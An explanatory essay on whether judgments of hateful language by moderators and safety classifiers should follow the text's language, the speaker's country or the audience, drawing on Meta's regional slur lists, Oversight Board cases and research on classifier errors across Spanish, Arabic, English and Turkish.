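# Should judgments of harmful language follow the speaker's country or the language of the text?

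## How a word can be a slur in one country and harmless in another

Social media platforms and the companies behind AI assistants make *harm judgments*, which are decisions about whether a text is hateful, abusive or unsafe. A person, a program or an assistant can make them. Machines now make most harm judgments on social media, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a 2024 paper from the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The teams that build and test those machines mostly work language by language. This works well for Icelandic, which is spoken almost entirely in one country, but less well for a *shared language*, which people speak in several countries or communities with different norms.

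"Paki" is a neutral abbreviation for "Pakistani" in Pakistan but a racial slur in the UK, where it is still associated with street attacks on South Asians in the 1970s and 1980s. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the word in *From Languages to Geographies* to show that speakers of the same language can disagree about what is hateful.

In Spain, the verb *fregar* means to scrub or wash up, and a man who tells a woman to go and do it may be making a misogynistic jibe about her place. Ecuadorians use the same verb to mean pestering someone, without that undertone. A program that receives only the text cannot reliably tell which meaning is intended.

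### From a written policy to a verdict

Most harm judgments start from a written policy. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, bans direct attacks on people (as opposed to concepts or institutions) based on race, national origin, religion, disability, sex and several other "protected characteristics". It defines slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" based on these characteristics, often because of a history of discrimination and violence. Meta allows a slur if the user is condemning it, reporting on it or applying it to themselves, and the intention is clear.

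"Inherently" is an awkward term here because the same word can be intimidating in Bradford and just an abbreviation in Lahore. In practice, Meta allows for this by keeping separate slur lists for different regions, as it explains in *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*.

To apply a policy to millions of posts, a company usually needs examples labelled by *annotators*, people who read texts and mark each one as hateful or not. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) used a typical labelling procedure in five countries: Australia, the UK, Singapore, South Africa and the US. Annotators read definitions and examples of hate speech, then answered "hate", "non-hate" or "I don't know" for each post. The researchers collected five hate-or-not labels per post from each country, and the majority became that country's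 label, so a 3–2 split produced the same label as 5–0. The label can also depend on where the annotators are from. One post containing an Australian slur for Aboriginal people was labelled hate in Australia, the UK and South Africa, but non-hate in Singapore and the US.

A *safety classifier* is a model that labels text as allowed or not allowed under a policy. Traditional classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), they are not given the policy and have to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. If every annotator was British, British usage becomes an unwritten part of the rule.

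A classifier normally outputs a number. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its free moderation service, describes a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, where a higher score means more confidence that the text belongs in the category, plus a true-or-false "flagged" result. A developer can pick a *threshold*, say 0.5, and block whatever scores above it, although OpenAI advises using the scores as signals for the developer's own policy, not as an automatic block. The sample requests in the guide include the name of a model and the content to classify, but nothing about where the speaker or the reader is.

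Newer systems, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, can judge a text by reasoning from a policy that the developer has written. A developer could therefore write one rule for Pakistan and another for the UK without retraining the model. However, OpenAI has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy, and reasoning takes more time and computing power. For its own products, the company often uses a small, fast classifier to pick out content that needs a closer look. The system also needs a way to determine which country's rule applies to a text.

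An assistant such as ChatGPT makes a harm judgment whenever it answers, refuses or gives a weaker answer. OpenAI teaches its main reasoning models its safety policies directly, so that they can reason about the policies before responding, and adds classifiers that check inputs and outputs. A request to translate a cousin's message containing "Paki" may have to pass both the model's own reasoning and the classifiers.

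All of these systems can also take extra information alongside the text, such as a country or a dialect. *Conditioning* means supplying this information so that the judgment of the same words can change.

### Meaning and norm

Two quite different things can change with the country. One is what the words mean. The other is whether people find that meaning acceptable.

*Coger* is the everyday verb for "take" in Spain, but in most of Latin America it means "have sex". *BERTIN* (2022), a paper on a Spanish language model of that name, reports that the model chose *coger el autobús* for taking the bus. The phrase is normal in Madrid but has an unintended sexual meaning in much of Latin America. This reflects a difference in what the verb means, not in attitudes towards sex.

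*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) gives the example of LGBT issues, which people in the US may frame as a matter of individual rights and people in many Arab countries may see as a violation of traditional moral codes. Two readers can agree on what a post about a gay couple means and still disagree about whether it should be allowed.

Outsiders can misjudge a comment because they don't know what it refers to or because they don't share the local feeling about its subject. In a small user study, *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) had non-native moderators judge Korean comments. They didn't recognize some references, such as the Northwest Youth League, an anti-communist group of the 1940s. They also marked a comment about "rooting out" pro-Japanese collaborators as offensive because "root out" sounded violent to them. They could read the words but didn't share the Korean feeling about collaborators,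 which makes the comment unobjectionable to Korean readers.

A "non-hate" label from annotators in another country is poor evidence that a word is harmless there. When American annotators label a post with an Australian slur as non-hate, they may think the word is acceptable, or they may never have seen it. Lee and colleagues present the post as one that takes culture-specific knowledge to judge, which suggests that the annotators didn't know the word, even though they could have answered "I don't know".

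Norms can also differ within a country. Some younger British Pakistanis use "Paki" as a friendly word among themselves, but others find it unacceptable from anyone.

Questions of meaning and questions of norms call for different remedies. A question of meaning usually has an answer, and a system with better information can find it. A question of norms leaves the system's builders with a choice, since they may know what a community disapproves of and still decline to enforce it. Much of the research bears on only one of these questions. For example, an experiment in which a classifier misinterprets Chilean slang is good evidence that the classifier needs better data on Chilean Spanish, but no evidence that a platform should adopt majority opinion in Chile.

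### What a judgment could follow

"The speaker's country" can refer to the speaker's variety, locale or location. A *variety*, or dialect, is a regional form of a language, such as Chilean Spanish or Moroccan Arabic. A speaker's *locale* is the community whose usage and norms the speaker follows, and researchers usually approximate it by country. *Location* is where the person or device physically is.

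A speaker's country is hard to determine from tweets. Tonneau and colleagues wanted to know which countries' speakers appear in collections of hateful tweets, and they could use the location in a user's profile or the coordinates attached to some tweets. People leave the profile field blank, write "Planet Earth", or name a place that doesn't match their device's location. Coordinates are even rarer, and they may not show where a user is from if the user is travelling.

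Suppose a man from Quito has lived in Madrid for eight years. On a work trip to Berlin, he loses patience with a Spanish woman in an online group for his Madrid neighbourhood and writes *vete a fregar a otro lado*. To an Ecuadorian this means "go and bother someone else", but in Madrid it can read as "go and do the washing-up somewhere else".

| What the judgment follows | In this case | Result |
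|---|---|---|
| Language of the text | Spanish | Whichever sense the builders took as standard |
| Variety | Ecuadorian Spanish | Rude but harmless, if six words are enough to identify the variety |
| Speaker's locale | Ecuador, perhaps partly Spain by now | Probably harmless |
| Speaker's current location | Germany | No help with either reading |
| Audience or target | A woman in Madrid | Possibly a sexist insult |
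| Law of a place | Spain, Germany or both | Whether the post is lawful, which is a separate question |

Neither reading is a mistake, because the speaker's locale is the better guide to what he meant and the audience is the better guide to how people took the remark. The law can differ from both. Separately from its ordinary rules, Meta lets users in the European Union file a legal removal request for posts they think break their country's hate speech laws.

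When a woman in Quito writes to her neighbours there, all six rows lead to the same judgment, so a system can use any of them. The choice matters for migrants, travellers and conversations that cross borders, which are fairly common on public platforms.

### Errors in both directions

*Over-enforcement* is removing or refusing acceptable text, and *under-enforcement* is letting harmful text through. The Oversight Board has seen both in its cases. A nudity classifier removed an Instagram picture showing symptoms of breast cancer, part of an awareness campaign popular in Brazil, even though the picture had "Breast Cancer" written at the top in Portuguese. Meta also left up a Polish post that urged transgender people towards suicide, using an image of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag and a line about curtains that hang themselves. The Board thinks weak competence in language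 and context can lead to both kinds of error.

A platform that looks only at the word "Paki" will fail one group or another. If it treats the word as a slur everywhere, it will delete Pakistanis' remarks about their own cricket team, and if it treats the word as an abbreviation everywhere, it will leave up abuse of British South Asians.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that this is a general problem, and that both errors come from judging a message by its vocabulary and surface form rather than by what it does. They ran five openly available systems on test sentences in eleven languages. Some sentences were harmless but looked like hate, for instance because they quoted hateful speech to answer it. Others were hateful but contained no slur or explicit insult. (Sabadin and Harding work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems.)

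One of the five systems was a toxicity classifier that flagged a text at a score of 0.5. Its typical score on the harmless sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, a language that does not appear on its developers' list of training languages. With one threshold for everybody, the errors came out differently:

| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Veiled hate missed |
|---|---|---|
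| French | 42% | 54% |
| Portuguese | 58% | 25% |

Portuguese speakers got more false alarms and French speakers got less protection, though nobody had decided that they should. Changing the threshold would not have helped either group, because the classifier ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones only slightly better than chance in both languages. As Sabadin and colleagues point out, a setting that reduces false alarms for a dialect's speakers also reduces their protection.

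They compared languages without splitting any of them by country, but the same mechanism can operate within a language. If a classifier gives ordinary Ecuadorian posts higher scores than ordinary posts from Spain, a single threshold for Spanish will affect Ecuadorians the way this one affected Portuguese speakers.

### Four shared languages

English is the extreme case of a language shared across countries. Lee and colleagues count more than 50 countries that use it, including Singapore and South Africa, where it is an official language but not the main one for many people.

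*Elote, Choclo and Mazorca*, by España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño, reports that Spanish is official in 20 countries and has the second-largest number of native speakers of any language. Its varieties differ most in vocabulary, which includes slurs (the paper's title gives three words for corn). Yet the paper reports that the available text collections and the models trained on them generally treat Spanish as one language.

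*ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arabic speakers across the region use Modern Standard Arabic in formal settings but dozens of dialects in everyday talk, each with its own vocabulary and grammar. A filter trained on Modern Standard Arabic can miss harm in a dialect. "The language of the text" is therefore ambiguous in Arabic, even without considering the speaker's country.

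Turkish, by contrast, is spoken mostly in Turkey, so Tonneau and colleagues left it out when they compared countries within a language, though their wider survey of hate speech datasets included it. A single standard based on usage in Turkey would suit most speakers. It would suit Turkish Cypriots less well, and perhaps also the large Turkish-speaking communities in Germany and elsewhere in Europe. The way a third-generation Berliner's friends talk may match neither usage in Turkey, as the language would suggest, nor usage in Germany, as the phone's location would.

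There are three main positions on what a judgment of harm should follow. The first is the language of the text, so that a platform or developer holds everyone who writes in that language to the same standard, wherever they are. The second is the speaker's country, because that is where the speaker learned what the words mean and what people will tolerate. The third is the people addressed, together with *stated context*, which is what a user or the business deploying the system says about place or audience, as opposed to what the system infers.

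## The case for one standard for everyone who writes in a language

The simplest way to judge the remark by the man from Quito is to ignore where he comes from. His Spanish sentence should get the same verdict it would get if anyone else had written it.

Most people who defend this approach argue for one standard for the whole world and say little about languages. A global rule becomes a standard for each language when a company builds a classifier, because a rule against slurs has no effect until someone decides which Spanish, Arabic or Turkish words are slurs. Meta explains in *The Community Standards apply the same to everyone, everywhere*, a page last updated in November 2024, that it has one set of rules because its services are "global communities". When YouTube removes a video for breaking its rules, the video disappears in every country, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

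### Why a platform might want a single rule

People should be able to tell in advance what will get a post removed. International human rights law already requires this of governments. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, David Kaye (2018), then the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, explains that a law restricting speech must separate lawful from unlawful expression with "sufficient precision" and limit officials' discretion, and that secret restrictions fail this test. He wants companies to apply human rights standards too, and the Carter Center quotes the report's advice that they treat human rights law as the "authoritative global standard", not "the varying laws of States".

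A rule that follows the speaker's country is harder for writers to predict. A woman writing in Spanish might have to know the norms of 20 countries, and which country the platform has assigned her to. With a single rule, she can read one policy. Mark Zuckerberg has made a similar argument about the internet as a whole. According to Facebook's *Charting a Way Forward on Online Content Regulation* (2020), he thought people who use dozens of services with different policies needed "a more standardized approach".

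A single rule also makes it easier to treat similar texts the same way. Facebook's first content standards left a lot to the discretion of individual employees. The company later added clear definitions because no two people have identical views of what counts as hate speech or bullying. In *Facebook's Community Standards*, Monika Bickert (2017), who was in charge of Facebook's content policy, argues that the company can be consistent across the world only by being as objective as possible. If verdicts depended on the speaker's country, a British user might have a comment containing "Paki" removed while a Pakistani user's identical comment in the same thread stayed up. Many people accept that kind of distinction offline, but a platform would have to explain it to the British user and correctly identify both users' countries.

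Posts also cross borders. In *Charting a Way Forward*, Bickert (2020) says that internet companies generally keep one set of global policies because country-specific ones would interfere with communication between countries. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a related complaint about national laws in its comments on Kaye's report. It says that laws like Germany's NetzDG, which makes large platforms remove content that breaks certain German laws, create divisions on an "inherently global internet".

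With one rule, nobody gains by lying about their location. YouTube says it doesn't consider the uploader's IP address, which usually reveals the country, when deciding whether to remove a video under its policies. It also warns that it can't distinguish a person in a country from someone using a virtual private network (VPN) there. If "Paki" were allowed in posts from Pakistan, a harasser in Leeds could get around the ban by connecting through Lahore. One rule also helps protect privacy, because a platform doesn't have to guess where its users are from to apply it. YouTube still has location data, since it uses IP addresses to publish removal figures by country, but its single rule limits what it does with that data.

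The last reason is that a single standard gives a classifier more data to learn from. Suppose a team has 20,000 labelled Spanish posts, spread evenly over 20 countries. A classifier for Honduras alone would learn from only 1,000 of them. Most threats and insults that Mexicans and Argentines labelled would mean the same in Honduras, so Hondurans would benefit from a classifier trained on all 20,000.

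Some developers also pool data across languages. *CREST* (2025) sorted 100 languages into groups of similar ones, picked one or two with plenty of data from each group, and trained a single classifier on those 13. The classifier was intended to cover all 100 without labelled examples in each. If Portuguese data can help with Galician, Mexican Spanish data should help even more with Honduran Spanish.

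Sabadin and colleagues give a deeper reason to expect this to work. Asking a child to keep a secret, demanding a payment and cutting someone off from their friends are harmful acts in every language, though the words differ. A system that recognized these acts could apply one rule to everybody. They present this as a hypothesis, because the test sets they would need don't exist yet. The approach also seems more promising for grooming and scams than for slurs, where much of the harm depends on what the word means to the people who hear it.

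### How current classifiers specify languages

Developers of safety classifiers mostly define their products' coverage by language and type of harm. The table draws on Microsoft's *Language support* and Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. It also draws on *SalamahBench* (2026), which tests classifiers on Arabic dialects, and *Lost in Localization* (2025), which compares the categories that commercial services use.

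| Classifier | Languages | Harm categories |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | A list of names and codes; eight languages got special training | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Several, through expert-written and translated examples | A standard list from MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks |
| PolyGuard | 17, through machine translation | The same MLCommons list |
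| Perspective API (Google) | 18 | Toxicity, insult, threat, identity attack and others |

Microsoft's list has one row and one code for Arabic, as it does for Albanian. The service detects the language of a text automatically, so a developer doesn't need to specify it.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier for 46 languages, has more detailed instructions. Its developers wrote harmful and harmless examples in English and had AI models translate them. The instructions for each language cover script, formality, loanwords and the need to sound like a native speaker. They don't specify a country, so a Spanish translation could follow usage in Spain or Chile.

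Developers also report accuracy by language. *CultureGuard* (2025) compared several models, including Llama Guard 4, which scored 74 out of 100 in English, 65 in Spanish and 58 in Arabic, and PolyGuard, which scored 88, 85 and 84. A score of 65 for Spanish could mean 65 in every Spanish-speaking country, or 75 in Spain and 50 in Honduras.

Perspective API is the older tool that did most to establish this approach. Jigsaw, a Google unit, launched it in 2017 to score how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Developers could name the language of a comment or let the service detect it. According to Google's technical specification, the service returns an error if it doesn't support the language. Jigsaw's list of supported languages has one entry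 each for Arabic, English and Spanish, and none for Turkish. The only entry that suggests a local variety is Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. The closure is therefore not evidence for or against scoring by language, which the newer classifiers in the table still do.

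### Equal texts and unequal meanings

The equal-treatment argument assumes that two copies of a text are alike in the way that matters. Hartmann and colleagues criticize Perspective for giving a sentence the same score in every context, although how toxic people find it depends on who says it, to whom, and in what community. Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats". A strange man might send this to a 13-year-old, and so might her older brother, if he were planning a surprise present. A system that uses only the words judges both messages the same way, so it gets one of them wrong.

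Applying a single verdict to "Paki" in Lahore and in Leeds treats the two texts alike but the two speakers very differently. Consistency still has some value, because it protects users from the whims of individual moderators. But it doesn't determine which features of a message ought to count, and a rule that depended partly on the audience could be just as consistent.

Similarly, people who share the usage behind a single rule can easily foresee how it will be applied, but others may not. A policy that bans slurs may be clear, but an Ecuadorian who has only ever used *fregar* to mean "bother" has no reason to expect a classifier to read the verb as offensive.

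Verdicts can also change while the rule stays the same. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The scores changed because Jigsaw had retrained the model, and it had not published a record of the changes. A company that wants its standard to be foreseeable therefore has to publish its policy, say when the classifier changes, and ideally say which usage it takes as standard.

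As the argument from borders shows, a platform has to choose between readings when a post from Quito reaches Madrid, but it doesn't follow that the platform should make the same choice when a post from Quito reaches only Quito.

### Whose standard is the neutral one?

Brookings' *History explains why global content moderation cannot work* points out that even the US and Europe have long disagreed about what to restrict. Americans have worried more about sexual content, and Europeans more about hate speech and violence. A book by Henry Miller came out in France in 1934, thirty years before a decision that helped end American obscenity restrictions. A platform with one rule on nudity therefore has to favor one view over another.

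Quillette's *A Single Global Standard for Internet Content Regulation* (2019) argues that Facebook's and Twitter's standards reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. It cites a 2015 Pew survey of 38 countries, in which Americans and Western Europeans were unusually tolerant of sexually explicit and religiously offensive speech. The article mainly opposes a standard that governments would impose on all major platforms, and objects less to restrictive rules that a company adopts on its own.

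Kaye's report gives some support to both sides. It cites a warning from the UN's Human Rights Committee that limits on speech to protect public morals should not come "exclusively from a single tradition". This counts against treating American norms as universal, but also against enforcing whatever the majority in each country disapproves of. A shared basis in human rights does not require identical rules either. *But Facebook's Not a Country*, an essay on how companies should interpret human rights law, argues that companies shouldn't all use the same rules, just as countries needn't pass the same laws.

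A country can also become the standard for a language without anyone arguing for it. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, built a safety test from official AI rules and policies in 13 "language settings" to get away from general, translated tests. Yet they used Saudi Arabia's rules for Arabic, US rules for English, and the EU's AI Act for Spanish, with Spain as the country. Only French has two versions, one for France and one for Canada. The instructions for writing test questions specify the norms of "the {language}-speaking region", as if each language had only one. The researchers recruited people by language to check a sample of the results, so a Mexican could have checked questions about Spain's rules.

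The test shows how easily "Spanish" becomes "Spain" when a project needs one entry per language, though it is about AI regulation and doesn't show how a classifier would handle a slur. The same can happen with training data, where some countries supply far more examples than others. Pooling data across countries then helps a small variety when its words mean the same as elsewhere, but hurts it when the meanings differ. If 95 of every 100 posts with *fregar* come from Spain, the classifier will learn Spain's usage and treat the Ecuadorian examples as noise.

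### Wider training data and human review

Defenders can reply that these are faults in the data. On this view, the platform should keep one rule and teach the classifier how people in more countries talk. Facebook took a similar position in *Updating the Values That Inform Our Community Standards* (2019), which states that the standards apply to everyone, then adds that words affect people differently depending on their "local community, language or background". Meta's regional slur lists fit this pattern, since the ban on slurs is the same everywhere but the listed words vary by region.

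Some evidence suggests that data can help. Sabadin and colleagues discuss an earlier test of four classifiers, two of them commercial. All four handled harmless swearing ("a great fucking idea") almost perfectly. But when people used a slur in a friendly or proud way about their own group, the classifiers were right only 18% to 40% of the time. Sabadin and colleagues think the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few harmless slurs. Adding more harmless slurs might therefore fix many of the errors.

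More capable systems haven't yet solved the problem for every language. They were better at telling hateful sentences from harmless lookalikes in nine of the 11 languages tested, but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

More data also can't supply information that the text lacks. Even a classifier trained on plenty of Spanish from both Ecuador and Spain can at best give *vete a fregar a otro lado* a middling score. That is better than a confident mistake, but somebody still has to decide what happens to the post.

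A human reviewer could judge posts that have two readings. YouTube generally sends videos that its systems flag to trained reviewers, unless it is highly certain that the videos break the rules. The reviewers work around the world, and creators can appeal. But the classifier must first detect that a post has two readings, and a score that reflects only the model's confidence may not show this. Hartmann and colleagues want future tools to report how much people agree about a text, which would help identify contested cases.

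A reviewer from Madrid may disagree with one from Quito about *fregar*. To choose between them, or to give either the context they need, the platform must learn something about the speaker or the audience. A defender of the single standard can accept this, because the platform would need that information only for the small share of posts that reach a reviewer, and could avoid collecting everyone else's location.

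## The case for judging by the speaker's country

People who want harm judgments to follow the speaker's country would have the reviewer from Quito judge *vete a fregar a otro lado*. The man who wrote it learned the verb in Ecuador, so a reader in Madrid who takes it as sexist has misunderstood him, and a platform that removes the post acts on that misunderstanding.

Judging by the speaker's country helps victims as well as speakers. Someone who wants to humiliate a neighbour will pick a word that hurts locally, and moderators elsewhere may never have heard it. A platform that applies one country's usage to a whole language will therefore remove words that are harmless in other countries and leave up some insults used there.

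*Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, gives an example of the first error. North African content creators noticed that Instagram instantly hid any comment containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"). People across the Arab world say this in prayer and to express joy, but it can also appear in terrorist material. A researcher at a social media company guessed that nobody in the room could have warned the team while it was training the model, which would explain why such an ordinary phrase was treated as dangerous.

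Judging by country may also make verdicts easier to predict. Most people know how their neighbours talk better than they know a platform's policy.

The case for judging by the speaker's country is stronger for deciding what words mean than for deciding what people may say. For example, a platform could trust Ecuadorians on what *fregar* means without letting them decide what other Ecuadorians may post about women.

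### How Meta puts a word on a local list

Meta's slur lists are a large-scale attempt to account for local meaning. Each list belongs to a *market*, which Meta defined for the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) as "a combination of country(ies) and language(s)/dialect(s)". A market can include several countries, so this only approximates judging by country.

In August 2022, Meta published an account of how it makes the lists:

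1. A regional team studies how people in the market use a word, what they mean by it and how common it is on Meta's platforms. The team can also draw on news articles and academic research.
2. Staff collect and assess at least 50 pieces of content containing the word.
3. Policy teams check the evidence against Meta's rule on slurs.
4. Once a year, operations staff and the regional team review the list and decide whether each word is still offensive enough to stay on it.

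Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures* describes a longer version with another step after the third, in which public policy and communications teams look at the proposed word "from a government regulation and local culture perspective". This step could catch a mistake about local usage, but it could also let a government's views influence what counts as a slur.

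Under their guidance, reviewers don't have to remove a listed word if the speaker is condemning it, reporting on it, applying it to themselves, using it in an explicitly positive way or using it with an alternative meaning. The last exception matters most in a shared language, because it could keep reviewers from removing a word that is a slur in one country but means something unrelated in another, provided that they know the second meaning.

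### Which reviewer sees the post

Meta sorts posts into review queues by language and region, and language generally counts for more. The Southern Cone queue, for example, takes posts from Chile, Uruguay, Argentina and Paraguay that are mainly in Spanish, so a reviewer on that queue may have to judge slang from four countries.

When a post is in a language that doesn't belong to the market it comes from, a "catch all" rule sends it to the markets most relevant for that language, so a French post from Argentina goes to a French queue. The man from Quito was in Berlin when he wrote his remark. If Meta's German market doesn't cover Spanish, the rule would send his post to a Spanish-speaking market. Spain, Mexico and the Southern Cone all seem to qualify, and the rule doesn't require a reviewer who knows Ecuadorian usage.

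Meta also has a way to catch slurs from other markets. If a post contains a slur in a different language from the rest of the text, the review software flags the word as a possible violation in every market's queue. This could catch a Turkish slur in a German sentence. But as Meta describes it, the flag depends on the change of language, so it may not catch a Mexican slur in a Spanish post from Chile, which is the more typical problem when countries share a language.

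When a post lacks context and no exception applies, Meta leans towards treating it as a violation. This default is hardest on short comments, which often have little context. It also means that mistakes in the lists do more harm, because a reviewer who is unsure about a listed word will tend to remove the post.

### What Meta has changed since 2022

Meta has changed the process since it published that account. The Oversight Board's *Political dispute ahead of Turkish elections* (2023) describes the 50-item requirement as part of Meta's previous process. Meta had concluded that this process was poorly documented, relied on subjective criteria and was "inconsistently applied". In May 2023, Meta stopped defining slurs as "inherently offensive" words and adopted the current definition, which refers to exclusion and intimidation.

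Meta also tested a new two-step audit. Staff first study a word's history and use to see whether it meets the definition. If it does, they measure how people use it on the platform, including how many sampled posts fall under an exception.

The frequency of the audits is less clear. Meta's *Videos Criticizing a Turkish Government Official’s Response to the Turkey Earthquake* (2023) says the company audits the lists yearly, but that the timing and length depend on local language capacity and competing priorities. By June 2025, the company was describing yearly audits plus extra ones around elections and crises, according to Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024). It also promised to show outside partners any significant changes before finalizing a list. But according to the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, published in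 December 2025, the frequency of audits depends on how Meta allocates its resources, so Meta seems to plan yearly audits without guaranteeing them.

The country now affects both which slurs Meta looks for and how hard it looks. In January 2025 Meta said it would rely less on automated detection of hateful conduct and more on reports from users. It kept automatic detection and removal in countries in crisis and also used them in Kenya ahead of the 2027 election. The same kind of insult could therefore be removed within minutes in one country and stay up in another until somebody reports it.

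Meta is also replacing many of the people who worked through the queues. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta would use fewer outside moderators and more AI. By June, AI had replaced about half of human moderation on Facebook and Instagram, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026). Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online and can interpret regional slang and code words.

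An AI system that can interpret slang from every region doesn't need a queue to route text to the right reviewer, but it still has to identify which region's meaning applies.

### Where a local list applies

*Reclaiming Arabic words* concerned an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture. In November 2021 the account posted pictures of words that people use to demean effeminate men, including *zamel*. The user wrote in the caption that they didn't condone the words and wanted to "reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms".

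Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post at different times. Two decided to leave it up or restore it, and three judged it hate speech. Meta permanently restored it only because an employee happened to flag it for a more senior review. The Oversight Board called the removal a clear error, since Meta's policy allows people to discuss and reclaim slurs.

Meta had used signals such as location, language and dialect to assign the post to two markets, Arabic and Maghreb (north-west Africa). After the Board took the case, Meta reassessed *zamel* and removed it from the Arabic list but kept it on the Maghreb list. This seems to be how a local standard should work, banning a word where people use it as a slur and allowing it elsewhere.

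However, the Board couldn't work out where the word was now banned. Meta had said that its ban on slurs was global but that it designated slurs by market, and that its policy prohibited a listed word "in that market". This could refer to posts that people write in the Maghreb, posts about the Maghreb or posts that people in the Maghreb see. The three readings give different results:

| Post using *zamel* as an insult | List follows origin | List follows subject | List follows audience |
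|---|---|---|---|
| A man in Tunis insults a neighbour on a local page | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| A man in Cairo insults a Tunisian singer, and only friends in Cairo see it | Doesn't apply | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| A man in Cairo insults an Egyptian actor on a page popular in Tunisia | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies |

Only the first reading follows the speaker's country. Even then, "origin" may mean the speaker's location. A Tunisian student who posted the word from Paris would then count as outside the Maghreb, although the student and most of their friends might know it as a slur.

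The Board asked Meta to explain which reading it used. Meta replied with its account of the queues, including the Southern Cone example, and marked the recommendation complete. But the queues determine only who reviews a post, not whether a reviewer in Cairo should enforce a word that is only on the Maghreb list.

### Wrong country or missed exception?

Some of Meta's best-known errors with slurs look like failures to understand how a country uses a word, but they could have any of three causes. A reviewer may have applied another country's usage, overlooked a use that the policy permits, or correctly applied a list that was wrong.

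The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts that Meta removed, then restored after the Board asked about them. The table adds three cases where the list was the problem.

| Word and place | What Meta did | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| "Cholo", Ecuador | Removed a friendly comment | Missed a positive use that is common in Ecuador |
| "Ibne", Germany | Removed a video by a Turkish speaker in Berlin | Missed self-reference |
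| A slur for gay men, Greece | Removed an interview with a drag queen | Missed self-reference |
| "Cracker", US | Removed a rap battle | Missed self-reference, according to Meta |
| "Chamar", India | Removed a video about a Dalit revolutionary | Missed the purpose of raising awareness |
| "Tugeges", Kenya | Removed a political comment | Word wrongly on the list |
| "İngiliz uşağı", Turkey | Removed three news posts | Phrase wrongly on the list |
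| "Murzyn", Poland | Left up a party's anti-immigration meme | Word missing from the list, according to most of the Board |

The Ecuadorian case comes closest to a mistake caused by overlooking the speaker's country. Under a photo of a singer's band, a user told a friend that he had to be on the next tour and sent affection to "my cholo". People in Ecuador and elsewhere in Latin America have used the word to demean Indigenous and mixed-race people from poorer backgrounds, but some now use it with pride. Meta restored the comment because Ecuadorians often use "cholo" endearingly.

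Knowing the speaker's country would have helped the reviewer but not settled the case, because "cholo" can also be an insult in Ecuador. The reviewer would still have had to notice that one friend was inviting another to a concert tour.

In the Berlin case, knowing the speaker's country would have helped even less. The user walked along a street and joked in Turkish about shocking the city's Turks as a Turkish-speaking *ibne*, a slur for gay men. The word was a slur and the user was applying it to themselves, whether their country was Turkey or Germany. But the joke depends on who was listening, which gives some support to judging by audience.

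In the other three posts of the bundle, Meta also seems to have known what the word meant but misunderstood how the speaker was using it. A different country's list would not have fixed that, but a reviewer with local knowledge might have, because people who know how a community talks are more likely to recognize that someone is reclaiming a word.

The Kenyan error was different, because the reviewers followed the list. In February 2025 a Facebook user dismissed a politician's statement as meant for *tugeges*. An automated system removed the comment and Meta gave the user a strike, which counts towards penalties on an account. A moderator then rejected the user's appeal. Meta had added the word to its list for Swahili markets in January 2024, on the understanding that it meant "retarded Kikuyu". (The Kikuyu are Kenya's largest ethnic group.)

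The Oversight Board found that many Kenyans now use the word for anyone who follows politicians blindly, whatever their ethnicity. It doubted that the word was a slur even when Meta listed it as one. Meta removed the word from its list in July 2025, after the Board started asking questions, and restored the comment five months after the user posted it. Meta had looked at the right country but had either misjudged how people there used the word or been too slow to notice that its use had changed.

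Meta's list for the Turkish market included "İngiliz uşağı" ("servant of the British"), an old political accusation of working for foreign interests. After the earthquakes of February 2023, a former member of parliament shouted it at Istanbul's mayor, and Meta removed videos of the confrontation that three news outlets had posted. This happened even though Turkish should have been an easy case for a local list, because most of its speakers live in one country.

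The posts received eight initial reviews in total, and only two reviewers found no violation. Most of the others were following Meta's guidance. Meta had no record of when or why it had listed the phrase. The Oversight Board, which could read the lists, also found many other questionable entries. Some lists were several pages long and others were much shorter, and some Board members thought obvious hate terms were missing.

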